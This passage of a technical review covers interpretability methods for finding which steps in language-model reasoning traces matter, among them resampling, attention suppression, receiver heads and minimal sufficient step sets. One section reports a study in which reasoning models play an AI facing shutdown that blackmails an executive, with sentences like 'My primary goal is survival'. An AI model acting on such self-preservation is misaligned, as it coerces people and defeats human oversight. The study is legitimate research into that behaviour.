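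Consequential steps are also rare, making up about 2% of steps with thinking off and even less with thinking on. One reason is that many problems are effectively solved from the start. With thinking on, 61% of responses were more likely than not to end in the correct answer from the first step onwards, compared with 24% with thinking off. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that their model solves 25% to 75% of the time, and ignored sentences after the point where over 98% of continuations reach the same answer. Their findings about plans therefore apply to problems that a model solves only some of the time, where a single step can change the outcome.

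### Ideas that come back later

The similarity filter checks only the sentence that takes the old one's place. The model may write something else there and return to the original idea ten sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, call the persistence of an idea its resilience. To measure it, they resample from the sentence and search the new text for the closest match. If the match is close enough, they resample again from there, and they count the rounds until the idea stays away. They then compute importance from continuations that never return to it:

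counterfactual++ importance of i = KL(answers when nothing like i appears from that point on ‖ answers with i)

The main test used a blackmail scenario rather than math problems. Four reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1, played an AI system with access to a company's email. The system learns that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and in some runs it blackmails him. Sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" had the lowest resilience, disappearing after one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. Planning sentences scored higher. Accounting for ideas that return changed the result, since plain counterfactual importance had shown little difference between sentence types.

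Plans may score high partly because of how counterfactual++ selects continuations. It selects them by what they contain later, and a continuation that never includes a plan to blackmail will seldom end in blackmail, so the measure partly selects on the outcome. This is less of a concern for the self-preservation sentences, since a model can threaten somebody without first writing that it wants to survive.

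If an idea always returns, the answer may depend on it, but there are no continuations without it to compare with. None of these measures deals well with cases where either of two different ideas would have been enough to reach the answer. Bogdan and colleagues say their analysis does not yet handle this second problem.

A sentence can have a low resampling score even if the model attended to it and used it. If the model would have restated a result anyway, resampling the sentence that states it barely changes the distribution of answers. But in the original trace, the model may have taken the result only from that sentence when generating later tokens.

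### Direct and total effects

The measures so far concern the final answer. To see how the steps of a trace depend on each other, Bogdan and colleagues also measured the effect of one sentence on another:

importance of i for j = P(j appears with i) − P(j appears without i, new sentence differs in meaning)

A later sentence j "appears" if the new text contains a sentence with a similarity of at least 0.8 to it. One problem asks how many more 4s than 8s there are in the page numbers of a 488-page book. A plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. The effect can also be negative. When the model added up its 4s, it made a later recheck of the 4s in the hundreds place less likely by 0.22. (The total was 187, one too few.)

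Small effects are unreliable. With 100 continuations in one group and perhaps 50 in the other, the standard error of the difference can reach about 0.09. Bogdan and colleagues list effects as small as 0.06, which chance could easily produce.

Like the other resampling measures, sentence-to-sentence importance captures a total effect. Attention suppression keeps the later text fixed and blocks attention to sentence i:

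suppression effect of i on j = mean over the tokens of j of log KL(predictions with and without the block)

Bogdan and colleagues call this the direct effect, but it is direct only in that it does not pass through changes in wording. The block applies to all later tokens, so the sentences between i and j also lose access to i, and their vectors change. Suppression therefore also detects effects that reach j through those sentences, which the attention weights from j to i would not show.

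Total and direct effects can differ in either direction. A decision to convert a number to decimal has a large total effect on the result, because without it the model might never do the conversion. But once the conversion is written out, the model can read the result from it, so blocking the decision may change little. An intermediate number can have a large direct effect on the line that reuses it and almost no total effect, because the model would have computed it in any continuation.

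As expected, the two measures agree only weakly. Across 20 traces, the rank correlation between the suppression and resampling matrices averaged 0.20 and was positive in 19. For sentences fewer than five places apart, where less can happen in between, it averaged 0.34. If both measures followed bell curves, they would put about 57% of pairs in the same order overall and 62% for these nearby sentences, compared with 50% for unrelated measures.

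Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, given that the measures capture different things and that resampling is noisy. That is reasonable, but we can't tell from the correlations how much of the mismatch is noise and how much is real disagreement between the measures. Some of the agreement may also come from distance, since under either measure a sentence probably affects its neighbours most. Comparing only pairs of sentences the same distance apart would remove this effect. Repeating the resampling with fresh continuations would show how consistent its results are, and so how high the correlation could be.

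Suppression is also an unnatural intervention, and Macar and colleagues found that unnatural interventions on the text can understate effects. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the blackmail traces. The model carried on as if nothing had changed in 24.5% of cases when the sentences were handwritten, compared with 11.4% when the model might have written them itself at that point. The natural insertions also changed the rate of blackmail far more than the handwritten ones. Suppression may distort effects similarly, although it changes the model's access to the text rather than the text itself.

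### How many bits 66666 needs

One trace shows what the measures pick out in practice. The problem asks how many binary digits, or bits, the hexadecimal (base-16) number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four bits, so five digits suggest 20. But 6 is 0110 in binary, and the zero at the front of the number doesn't count, so the answer is 19. The model starts with 20, converts the number to decimal as a check, and finds that 419,430 lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, which means 19 bits. It then repeats the calculation and looks for the reason for the difference. These are the sentences that matter most in the discussion by Bogdan and colleagues:

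| Sentence | Content |
|---|---|
| 8 | Five digits of 4 bits each make 20 bits |
| 12 | This needs checking, by converting the number or looking for a leading zero |
| 13 | Another way is to find the decimal value and count its bits |
| 32 | The last addition gives 419,430 |
| 43 | By this route, the answer is 19 bits |
| 46 | The calculations need checking again |
| 59 | The decimal value seems right |
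| 65 | Why is there a difference? |
| 66 | Perhaps because leading zeros don't count |

Under **resampling**, sentence 13 has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. The share of continuations that end in 19 falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13. Five of the alternatives that the model wrote in place of sentence 13 show why. Two led to the right answer, and one of these also proposed converting to decimal, so the filter should discard it as a repetition. Another began by writing the first digit as 0110, which shows the decisive zero, but the continuation still ended in a wrong answer.

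**Forced answers** don't show that sentence 13 is a turning point. If the model has to answer right after that sentence, its accuracy is 0%, because it has only decided on a method and the only result in the text is still 20.

**Attention suppression** gives different results from the other measures. Its strongest links run from sentence 12 to 43 and 66, from 43 to 65, and from 32 to 46 and 59. None starts at sentence 13. Sentence 12, where accuracy is still low, seems to affect both the discovery of the discrepancy and its explanation. This is plausible because sentence 12 already mentions leading zeros, 54 sentences before the model returns to them. Sentence 32 is an example of overdetermination. The model later recalculates 419,430 from the beginning, so it would probably have had the number by sentence 59 even without the earlier result, but suppression shows that it still uses sentence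 32 there.

Bogdan and colleagues use receiver heads, the 32 heads with the highest kurtosis, to divide the trace into stages: the decimal conversion, the conversion to bits, the discrepancy and the checks. These heads attend to sentences that begin a calculation or state a key conclusion. Many of these sentences also appear in the suppression links.

Bogdan and colleagues regard these accounts as complementary, and they do fit together. Sentence 12 raises a doubt, sentence 13 turns to a method that happens to work, and the later sentences come back to the doubt. But a careful reader could have divided the trace into much the same stages without looking at any attention weights, so the sensible stages make the heads a plausible explanation without showing that they are a faithful one. Different measures can also support different claims here. The overlap with suppression can be taken as evidence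 that receiver heads find important steps, but the largest change in the answer happens at a sentence from which no strong suppression link starts.

### The smallest set of steps that is enough

Another approach asks what one could leave out. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, look for a short set of steps from which the model can still reach the right answer. They delete many steps together, because deleting a single one rarely had any effect. A set T has to pass two tests:

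sufficiency(T) = share of 5 forced answers after T that are correct

attainability(T) = 1 − [PPL(T) − PPL(full trace)] ÷ [PPL(direct answer) − PPL(full trace)]

PPL is perplexity, which is low when the model gives the text a high probability. The second test, attainability, excludes sets that state the answer without the steps that make it likely. For example, "The answer is 19" would be sufficient on its own, but the model would be very unlikely to write it straight after a hard problem. If the perplexity is 2 for the full trace, 12 for the direct answer and 3 for the set, attainability is 1 − 1/10, or 0.9. Both scores must be at least 0.8.

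They first remove steps that give the answer away, then keep only the opening part of the trace that is just long enough to answer from. From this part they try to delete one step after another, keeping each deletion if the set still passes both tests. The order of the deletions can come from three sources:

- Gradients estimate each step's influence on later steps. The search keeps steps with a direct or indirect influence on the answer and deletes the least influential first.
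- An outside model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the text, marks steps that do not contribute and ranks the rest.
- A random order serves as the baseline.

The table shows the average size of the final set as a percentage of the steps in the opening part. Smaller sets are better. HARP is a collection of competition problems, and MATH-500 contains 500 problems selected from MATH.

| Model | HARP, random | HARP, outside model | HARP, gradients | MATH-500, random | MATH-500, outside model | MATH-500, gradients |
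|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.2 | 31.7 | 23.0 | 33.4 | 42.5 | 30.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 29.7 | 41.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 | 31.4 | 22.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.2 | 41.4 | 27.0 | 24.8 | 35.0 | 23.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.1 | 40.7 | 28.1 | 30.0 | 41.6 | 27.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 24.1 | 35.3 | 26.3 | 21.8 | 34.1 | 18.0 |

Nikankin and colleagues write that gradients consistently give the smallest sets. They do in nine of the ten comparisons, but the random order did better for OLMo on HARP. (The paper's appendix gives 20.1% instead of 26.3% for what appears to be the same quantity, and with that figure gradients would give the smaller set there too.) In the other nine comparisons, gradients beat the random order by only 1.7 to 4 percentage points, so most of the reduction comes from trying deletions in any order. The outside model's order was worse than random every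 time.

The strong results from a random order suggest that many traces contain several small sufficient sets. Suppose the answer needs step C and either A or B. A search that tries removing A first ends with B and C, while one that tries removing B first ends with A and C. The two sets are the same size, but A counts as important only in the second. A label from this procedure therefore shows that a step belongs to one sufficient set, but the original answer may not have depended on that step.

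The sufficiency test also relies on forced answers, so it probably has the same bias towards results, since a plan is little help to a model that has to answer immediately. In a random selection of steps from GPT-OSS-20B, the removable ones included "Let's analyze" and "Solve congruences", and most of the necessary ones were equations or calculations. But many equations were removable too, and Nikankin and colleagues could not find a convincing way to sort the necessary steps by function.

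### Finding important steps from the model's activity

Nikankin and colleagues then asked whether they could use the model's internal activations at a step to tell if the step is necessary. They trained a probe, a small two-layer network, on the activations of all layers, averaged over the step's tokens. The probe distinguished necessary from removable steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Activations at a step depend only on that step and the text before it, so they contain this information before the model has written anything that uses the step.

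The labels came from gradients, which are computed from the same network, so the probe might only have learned to predict gradients. To check this, Nikankin and colleagues trained new probes on labels from the random-order search. These reached 79.6% to 82.6% on HARP and 74.9% to 80.1% on MATH-500, while probes trained on random labels stayed at 50%. The probes therefore do not depend on the gradient ranking, although on MATH-500 they scored about 2 to 6 points higher with labels based on it.

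The 80% is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best score on the test steps from any point in training. The labeled data also left out borderline cases, since steps that the search deleted only in its second stage got no label. Nikankin and colleagues had already cut the 4,886 HARP problems given to OLMo to 1,087 by excluding those where the trace was unfinished, wrong or unnecessary, or where it was no longer sufficient without the steps that give the answer away.

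They conclude that activations contain information about importance that does not appear in the text, because Gemini reached at most about 60% when it judged the same kind of steps from the text. But a probe worked just as well when they trained it on the activations of a second model reading the first model's traces. The second model had only the text, so the text must contain enough to identify the necessary steps, at least with training on thousands of labelled examples, which Gemini did not have.

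Even training does not help models much in predicting advantage. Du and colleagues fine-tuned language models to find consequential steps from the text and scored them by precision averaged over all cut-offs, where chance is about 0.02. The models reached 0.07 to 0.10 on correct traces, although 0.51 to 0.64 was achievable given the noise in the labels. They reached 0.28 to 0.30 on incorrect traces, perhaps partly because these often go wrong where the model states its answer, which is easy to spot. Whether a step is necessary thus seems much easier to predict than whether it changed the odds, which is another sign that these are different properties.

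None of this work tests attention. Nikankin and colleagues used gradients to rank the steps and activations to train the probes. Attention heads help to produce those activations, but a probe does not show which component wrote the information or whether any later head retrieves it, so the results don't directly support claims about receiver heads. Their deletion procedure could easily be used for a direct test, by deleting steps in order of receiver-head score, lowest first, and checking whether the final sets are smaller than those from a random order.

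## Whether the most attended steps have the largest effects

If receiver heads pick out the steps that matter, the sentences they attend to most should also have the largest measured effects. Bogdan and colleagues compared attention with measured effects in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and found a consistent but weak relationship.

The measure of attention was each sentence's receiver-head score, computed from the 64 heads with the highest kurtosis. The measure of effect was the sentence-to-sentence importance from resampling, averaged over later sentences except the nearest four. Absolute values were taken before averaging, so a sentence that makes later ones less likely counts as much as one that makes them more likely. The rank correlation between attention and effect averaged 0.22 over the 20 traces (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.30) and was positive in 18 of them. When effects were measured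 by attention suppression instead, the average correlation was 0.19 (0.10 to 0.28).

If attention and effect were unrelated, 18 or more positive results out of 20 would turn up about once in 5,000 tries. The traces come from only 10 problems, two per problem, so they aren't fully independent, but some association almost certainly exists.

### What a correlation of 0.22 is worth

Suppose someone reads only the 14 sentences with the highest receiver-head scores in a 140-sentence trace, to find the 14 with the largest effects. If both measures followed bell curves and had a correlation of 0.22, the reader would find 2.6 of them on average, compared with 1.4 by choosing at random. In a randomly chosen pair of sentences, the one with more attention would have the larger effect about 57% of the time.

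That may be good enough for a first pass over thousands of traces. Bogdan and colleagues recommend the scores on roughly these grounds, since they take little compute and the other two methods take a lot. But a high score is far too weak to show that a particular sentence mattered.

Real effects probably don't follow a bell curve, since a few sentences may have large effects and most almost none. A rank correlation gives the order of two sentences with almost no effect as much weight as the order of two with large effects, so attention could be better or worse at finding the top few than we would expect from a correlation of 0.22. Counting how many of the 14 most attended sentences are also among the 14 with the largest effects would show which.

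The correlation of 0.22 is also for effects on later sentences. A sentence can change much of the later text without changing the answer, so we can't infer from this correlation how well attention predicts effects on the answer.

The result also doesn't show that choosing receiver heads helped, since random heads tend to favour the same sentences. Repeating the comparison with 64 random heads would test this. If they also reached about 0.2, choosing heads by kurtosis would have added nothing.

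### How noise lowers a correlation

Resampling estimates each effect from a limited number of continuations, and noise in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero. A standard formula describes by how much:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

The reliability of a measure is the correlation between two independent rounds of measuring the same thing, so it is 1 without noise. Suppose reliability is 0.8 for receiver-head scores and 0.5 for resampling effects. The square root of 0.8 × 0.5 is 0.63, so an observed correlation of 0.22 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.22 ÷ 0.63, or about 0.35. The reader in the example would then find 3.5 of the 14 sentences that truly matter most.

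These reliabilities are assumptions, and correcting for both makes attention look more useful than it would be in practice, because anyone who uses receiver-head scores has to use them with their noise. Correcting only for noise in the effects gives 0.22 ÷ √0.5, or 0.31. Even with both corrections, the effects would need a reliability of about 0.12 to raise 0.22 to a strong correlation of 0.7, and effects measured that unreliably would be nearly useless.

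The suppression result also weakly suggests that sampling noise is not the main problem. Suppression involves no sampling, yet its correlation with attention is no higher than resampling's. The evidence is weak because suppression has distortions of its own. Bogdan and colleagues could check how reliable resampling is with data they already have, by splitting each set of 100 continuations in half and comparing the effects from the two halves.

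Dropping the signs adds bias as well as noise. Even if a sentence has no effect, the continuations with and without it will differ slightly by chance, and without a sign, every such difference looks like an effect. These false effects can average 0.07 with 100 continuations in one group and 50 in the other, and 0.13 with 100 and 10. Calculations lose more continuations to the similarity filter than plans do, so their effects are probably more inflated. Since receiver heads favour plans, this would lower the correlation, and attention may be a somewhat better guide than it appears.

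### A small study of legal reasoning

JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz made a similar comparison outside mathematics in 2026, as their final project at ARENA, a training programme in AI alignment research. They had Claude 4.5 Opus write 92 criminal cases with ambiguous evidence, then asked reasoning models to judge each defendant guilty or innocent. In one case, police found 47 grams of cocaine in Steven Brooks's apartment. Having more than 28 grams creates a presumption of intent to sell, but Brooks said he used 3 to 4 grams a day and had bought in bulk for a discount.

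Most of the analysis covers the 18 cases in which ten attempts produced at least three verdicts each way. The team resampled sentences with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using 100 continuations. They repeated the experiment on five cases with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 10 continuations. Replacing certain sentences, called anchors, changed the share of verdicts by 40 to 100 percentage points. In both models, the anchors mostly recalled facts, unlike the anchors found in mathematics. JeaniceK and colleagues suggest that a verdict depends on bringing many facts together, whereas a calculation needs a strategy.

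They then compared these effects with attention averaged over the whole trace. The correlation was 0.23, and most anchors received less attention than the average sentence. Attention depended mostly on recency, so recent sentences received a lot of it whether or not they mattered. They also checked whether the sentence that gives the verdict attends to the anchors, and found no clear sign that it does, except in a few hand-picked examples.

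That second check may have measured attention at the wrong point. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) describes a task in which models weigh up a sequence of letters. After thinking, the models used the letters more evenly, but attention at the point of answering still went mainly to the first and last ones. The paper's explanation is that attention at the answer reflects only the last step of the computation, while a letter's effect reflects all of it. Similarly, a verdict could depend on a fact through a later sentence that summarized that fact.

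The 0.23 and the 0.22 from mathematics measure different things, so the 0.23 doesn't confirm the 0.22. JeaniceK and colleagues averaged attention instead of selecting receiver heads, measured effects on the verdict instead of on later sentences, and computed an ordinary correlation instead of a rank correlation. They never tested receiver-head scores against resampling. If anything, the similar result is a reason to suspect that selecting heads makes little difference.

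The attention analysis also seems to come from the small Qwen model, with five cases and 10 continuations per sentence. Two batches of 10 continuations from the same point often differ by 20 percentage points, so noise could hide a much stronger relationship. JeaniceK and colleagues say the weak correlation may be due to too little data.

They looked for receiver heads in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and found clear vertical stripes, with most of the high-kurtosis heads in layers 19 to 31, near the end of the network. Bogdan and colleagues found no trend towards late layers in the same model. The difference may be due to the legal text or to the length of the traces, since the reasoning about Brooks ends at sentence 26 and the mathematical traces were several times longer. The two findings may also be compatible, because a few heads in late layers can have extreme kurtosis without the average rising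 in later layers.

Finally, the team compared the sentences that stood out under its different methods, which also included removing sentences and forcing an early verdict. It saw very little overlap, and contrasts this with high correlations in *Thought Anchors*. But the correlation there between resampling and suppression averaged only 0.20, which would look like very little overlap to anyone comparing lists by eye. The team also used the 70B model for resampling and the 8B model for removing sentences, so it applied those two methods to different traces.

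### Agreement with labels

Some studies report much closer agreement, but they compare attention with someone's opinion of which sentences matter. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) trained a model on questions about what people in a story or conversation know and believe. In 100 examples, three PhD students marked the sentences that were enough to settle the answer. In 89% of these examples, the three input sentences with the most attention in the last layer included all the marked ones (or three of them, if more than three were marked).

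This makes the attention plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but testing whether it is faithful requires removing those sentences and seeing what happens. The figure is also hard to judge without knowing how long the texts are. If a story had six sentences and only one was marked, three random picks would include the marked sentence half of the time.

*ATTNPO* (2026) looks for heads that attend to essential reasoning steps and ignore redundant ones while the model writes its final solution. Three language models labelled the steps, and the data include only steps on which all three agreed. This removes some random errors but not mistakes the three models share. Nikankin and colleagues found that an outside model's ranking of steps was worse than a random order for finding a small sufficient set of steps. A head could therefore match such labels closely without tracking what the answer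 depends on.

### Position and distance

Receiver-head scores may depend heavily on features of the text that have little to do with its role in the reasoning. *Hiding in Plain Sight* compared how two models ranked the sentences in the same 128 traces, each through its own receiver heads. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had written the traces, and Llama-3.2-3B had not yet been trained on them. Their rankings correlated at 0.70 for mathematics and 0.67 for general exam questions. The models may agree because both respond to position, length or wording. If they agreed because both had identified the important sentences, the scores would probably predict effects much better than 0.22.

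Position can create a correlation between attention and effects even when content plays no part. This would happen in a trace of 120 sentences if the attention and the effect between any two sentences both equaled 1 divided by the distance between them. Sentence 20 would average 0.03 on both measures across the sentences after it, leaving out the nearest four, because those sentences are up to 100 away. Sentence 100 would average 0.09, because the sentences after it are at most 20 away. Both averages would rise with a sentence's position in the trace, and their rank correlation would be 1.

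Bogdan and colleagues describe this bias towards later sentences and an opposing bias towards earlier ones. Attention weights must sum to 1, so anchors have to share them. Early in a trace, two anchors might each get half of the attention, while 80 sentences later ten anchors might get a tenth each. Only early anchors benefit from the period with little competition. This dilution affects attention but not measured effects, so it would tend to weaken the correlation between them.

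Bogdan and colleagues see no reason why the two pressures should cancel out. They acknowledge that leaving out the nearest four sentences only partly addresses the first pressure. In exploratory analyses, they found no evidence that position invalidates their results, but they don't report those analyses, and they list position as a limitation.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* goes further when selecting heads by subtracting the average attention profile of all heads in a trace before computing kurtosis. This removes any preference the heads share. But it then scores sentences with the original attention, so position still influences which ones score highest. A better control would subtract the average attention and average effect at each distance from their respective matrices before correlating the scores. If the correlation of 0.22 fell to nearly zero, distance would have produced most of it.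 The correlation could also rise if dilution had been hiding a stronger relationship.

### Attention sinks and fixed targets

A head that always attends to the first sentence of a trace because of its position would have high kurtosis and rank among the top receiver heads.

Attention sinks could cause this problem in practice. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads* (2026) cites a finding that over 70% of heads treat the first token as a sink. That token normally belongs to the prompt, so it can't form a stripe in a matrix of the trace's sentences. But sinks also occur on other tokens, and some position encodings spread them over several places in the text. If a sink fell inside the trace, it would look just like a thought anchor.

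Two of the results that support receiver heads would be just as strong, or stronger, if certain heads had fixed targets. The same heads would have high kurtosis from one problem to the next, and they would agree on which sentences to attend to. The preference for plans is harder to explain this way because plans occur throughout a trace, though a head might treat a word such as "Wait" as a sink wherever it occurs.

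Bogdan and colleagues plot the attention of the highest-kurtosis head for all 20 traces but describe no check for sinks. One could check by swapping two sentences whose order doesn't matter and seeing whether the stripe moves with the content or stays in place. This test would miss sinks that move with a word, but Kobayashi and colleagues' correction for the lengths of the value vectors would help with those.

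### Repeated wording

Induction heads may attend to an earlier sentence just because later ones repeat its wording. In a likely example from the Brooks trace, JeaniceK and colleagues found that removing sentence 3 had a notable effect on sentence 19, but both sentences begin with "The prosecution says" and mention the threshold. Sentence 3 may have helped the model predict familiar phrases without contributing to its judgement. When the team removed facts from the indictment, this likewise mainly affected sentences that restated those facts.

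In the trace about 66666, the model adds 393,216 and 24,576 in sentence 29 and again in sentence 55. Blocking attention to the first sum would probably make the second one less predictable, even though the model could recompute the sum.

Unlike dilution, repetition is likely to inflate the correlation, because it can raise both attention and the measured effect. This is clearest for suppression, which measures how well the model predicts the exact words of later sentences. Resampling is less vulnerable because the model writes new text, but a later sentence still counts as present if something similar appears.

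Neither team controlled for repetition, although JeaniceK and colleagues propose looking for the circuits behind such links. A simpler test would be to paraphrase the earlier sentence so that it shares no distinctive words with later ones. If the attention and the effect both remained, the model would be using what the sentence states. Another test, without changing the text, would be to measure effects only on words that did not occur in the earlier sentence.

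### How many heads to count

Bogdan and colleagues used 64 heads for these correlations, 16 to compare sentence types, and 32 for the trace about 66666, all in the same model. They don't explain why the numbers differ. *Hiding in Plain Sight* used 32 heads to choose sentences for deletion and 28 to study sentence types.

The number of heads chosen might not matter much, but one correlation at one setting doesn't show whether it does. If high kurtosis marks the heads that track influential sentences, the correlation should be strongest for a small group of top heads and decline as heads with lower kurtosis are added. A plot of the correlation against the number of heads, from 1 to all 1,920, would test this. To rule out a lucky choice, one could pick the best number on half of the problems and report the correlation on the other half.

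### Deleting anchors from training data

*Hiding in Plain Sight* aims to stop competitors from training a smaller "student" model on the traces of a "teacher" model. It deletes thought anchors from each trace after the teacher has finished it, so the teacher's answers stay the same, but the traces should be less useful for training the student.

With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the student, deleting random sentences reduced the student's accuracy much less than deleting anchors did. This result comes from a graph in the paper, and the text gives no figures for it.

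This is weaker evidence than it seems that a high receiver-head score marks an important sentence, because the method chooses sentences mainly by type. It deletes expressions of uncertainty first, then plans, then self-checks, and uses the score only to order sentences within each type. With a limit of 10 deletions, traces lost an average of 9.86 sentences and 283 of their 1,307 tokens, which suggests about 45 sentences per trace. If the types were as common as in the traces of Bogdan and colleagues, about 6 of those sentences would express uncertainty and 7 would be plans. The method would then delete all 6 expressions of uncertainty and use the score only to choose which 4 of the 7 plans to delete.

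Deleting by score alone would probably have removed different sentences. In the paper's count of the ten highest-scoring sentences in each trace, calculations were the most common type. That count is rough because it relied on keywords and treated every sentence without one as a calculation. Even so, the comparison with random sentences mostly shows that doubts and plans are useful to a student. To isolate the effect of the score, one would train one student on traces without high-scoring sentences and another on traces without low-scoring sentences of the same type and similar length.

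Deleting anchors also harmed students only in some settings. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects, it did not reduce the accuracy of any of the three students. The experiment also measures what a student learns from a finished trace. A student could learn a valuable habit from a sentence such as "Wait, I should check this" even if the teacher would have reached the same answer without it.

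## Whether reasoning depends on the heads that look back

Switching off receiver heads while the model solves problems tests whether its reasoning depends on them. This test is more direct than correlating attention with effect, which can't show whether the heads contribute to reasoning. If reasoning does depend on them, accuracy should fall, and by more than it would if the same number of other heads were switched off.

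### Switching off receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues ran this test on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 1,920 attention heads. They removed the 128, 256 or 512 heads with the highest kurtosis and used 32 MATH problems that the intact model solves 10% to 90% of the time. The model tried each problem 16 times, and an attempt counted as wrong if it reached no answer within 16,384 tokens.

For the control, they removed the same number of heads from each layer, chosen at random from those that weren't receiver heads. Receiver heads in this model are more common in late layers, and late layers might matter more or less than early ones regardless of what their heads attend to. Matching by layer rules out layer position as the explanation for a difference in accuracy. The table gives accuracy with 95% confidence intervals.

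| Heads removed | Without receiver heads | Without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% (56.0 to 72.1) | 64.1% (56.0 to 72.1) |
| 256 | 48.8% (39.3 to 58.3) | 52.7% (43.0 to 62.5) |
| 512 | 27.7% (17.2 to 38.2) | 37.3% (27.5 to 47.1) |

Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. With 512 removed, the 9.6-point gap between the two kinds was significant (p = .02), and Bogdan and colleagues take it to suggest that receiver heads are more critical for reasoning than other heads.

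The control is weaker when 512 heads are removed, because some late layers then have more receiver heads than other heads. If 24 of a layer's 40 heads are receiver heads, the control must also remove 24, but only 16 others are available. Bogdan and colleagues handled this by removing the heads with the lowest kurtosis, which here are the 16 others and 8 receiver heads. A third of the heads removed from that layer are then the same in both conditions, which probably makes the difference between the conditions smaller than it would be without the overlap. Both conditions also leave the layer with only 16 working heads, so in such layers the experiment compares two ways of disabling most of a layer.

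The gap between receiver heads and control heads may begin before 512 heads are removed. Removing 256 receiver heads lowered the score by 15.3 points, compared with 11.4 for control heads. Removing 512 lowered it by 36.4 points, compared with 26.8. The drop was about a third larger for receiver heads both times, which suggests a modest difference that only became large enough to detect at 512. Removing other heads from the same layers would still have caused nearly three quarters of the damage.

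This is much less than one would expect if a few heads carried information from the decisive steps to later ones. The analyses of attention in this model used its top 16, 32 or 64 heads. The 128-head condition removed all of these, and accuracy did not change significantly. The confidence intervals are wide, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but reasoning clearly didn't collapse. In the 512-head condition, at least 448 of the removed heads were not used in any of those analyses.

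The experiment also does not connect the heads to particular sentences. A test of this could leave the receiver heads on and block only their attention to one sentence. If accuracy fell further when the blocked sentence had a high receiver-head score than when it had a low one, the heads would be carrying information from the sentences they attend to most.

An informal follow-up measured how removing receiver heads changes the importance of different types of sentence. The counterfactual importance of plans doubled and that of calculations fell. Removing random heads instead also made plans more important, while the other types fell to about zero. The follow-up used one problem and 12 continuations, half of which the similarity filter would typically discard, so the figures are too noisy to rely on. They are also hard to reconcile with the idea that receiver heads carry the influence of plans,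 since removing the heads should then make plans less important.

### Heads that look up one item at a time

Kurtosis doesn't measure what kind of information a head attends to. Other researchers started with a specific task, such as fetching the next item in a list, and searched for heads that perform it.

*Iteration Head* used controlled training to follow the iteration heads as they emerged, work out what they attend to, and measure how well the resulting reasoning skills transfer between tasks. In a general language model, a head's role is much harder to determine because the same head may take part in many unrelated tasks.

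In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched ordinary pretrained models for heads that copy information from earlier text. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle could answer. They counted a head as copying a token if the model was writing a token from the needle and the head's largest attention weight was on that token in the needle.

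retrieval score = needle tokens that the head copies ÷ all tokens in the needle

A head that copies 9 of a needle's 10 tokens scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model. Only 3% to 6% of heads averaged above 0.1, the threshold they set for a retrieval head. Base models already have retrieval heads, and fine-tuned versions largely keep the same ones, so these heads don't depend on training in reasoning.

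Switching them off harmed retrieval far more than switching off random heads. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the score for finding the needle was 63.6% without the top 20 retrieval heads and 94.7% without 20 random ones. Wu and colleagues then tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, with and without written reasoning. These are its scores with reasoning:

| Heads switched off | GSM8K accuracy |
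|---|---|
| None | 45.1% |
| 50 random heads | 34.4% |
| 100 random heads | 21.3% |
| 50 retrieval heads | 22.1% |
| 100 retrieval heads | 2.0% |

On GSM8K, every condition scored between 1.8% and 2.8% without written reasoning. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning depends on retrieval heads while direct answers rely on knowledge stored in the model. The GSM8K scores can't support the claim about direct answers, because a score of about 2% can hardly fall further. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, is a fairer test. Direct answers there stayed between 54% and 57%, whereas removing 100 retrieval heads lowered the score with reasoning from 43.6% to 24.8%, about the 25% expected from guessing. But removing 100 random heads also lowered it, to 29.3%. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, all scores with reasoning were between 9.3 and 14.2.

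Written reasoning may be more sensitive to damage of any kind. A damaged model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without an error only 35% of the time. This could explain why disabling random heads halved the GSM8K score. It does not explain why disabling retrieval heads did much more harm, unless those heads also matter more for things other than retrieval.

The sample errors suggest that they might be. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Without 100 retrieval heads, the model counted 6 sessions of 1 sprint each and got 360 metres instead of 540, so it had lost track of the question. In another, it left out the cost of some shoes, which is also a retrieval failure, but it made an arithmetic error too, calculating 3 × $16.50 as $59.10 instead of $49.50. In both problems, the facts it lost were in the question, so these errors don't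 support Wu and colleagues' claim that retrieval heads pass intermediate results on to later steps.

In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) separated attention to the prompt from attention to the trace. Their models had to count records about cities scattered through a passage of about 10,000 tokens. A model that reasons before answering usually lists the records one by one. Shan and colleagues measured the share of each head's attention that went to each record in the prompt just before the model listed it. They selected the heads with the highest average share, then switched them off on new passages, starting partway through the list. The table shows how many percentage points this added to the failure rates.

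| Model and heads switched off | Next item | Final count |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 128 selected heads | 60 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B, random heads in the same layers | 10 | 36.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, 6 selected heads | 80 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, random heads in the same layers | 6.7 | 56.7 |

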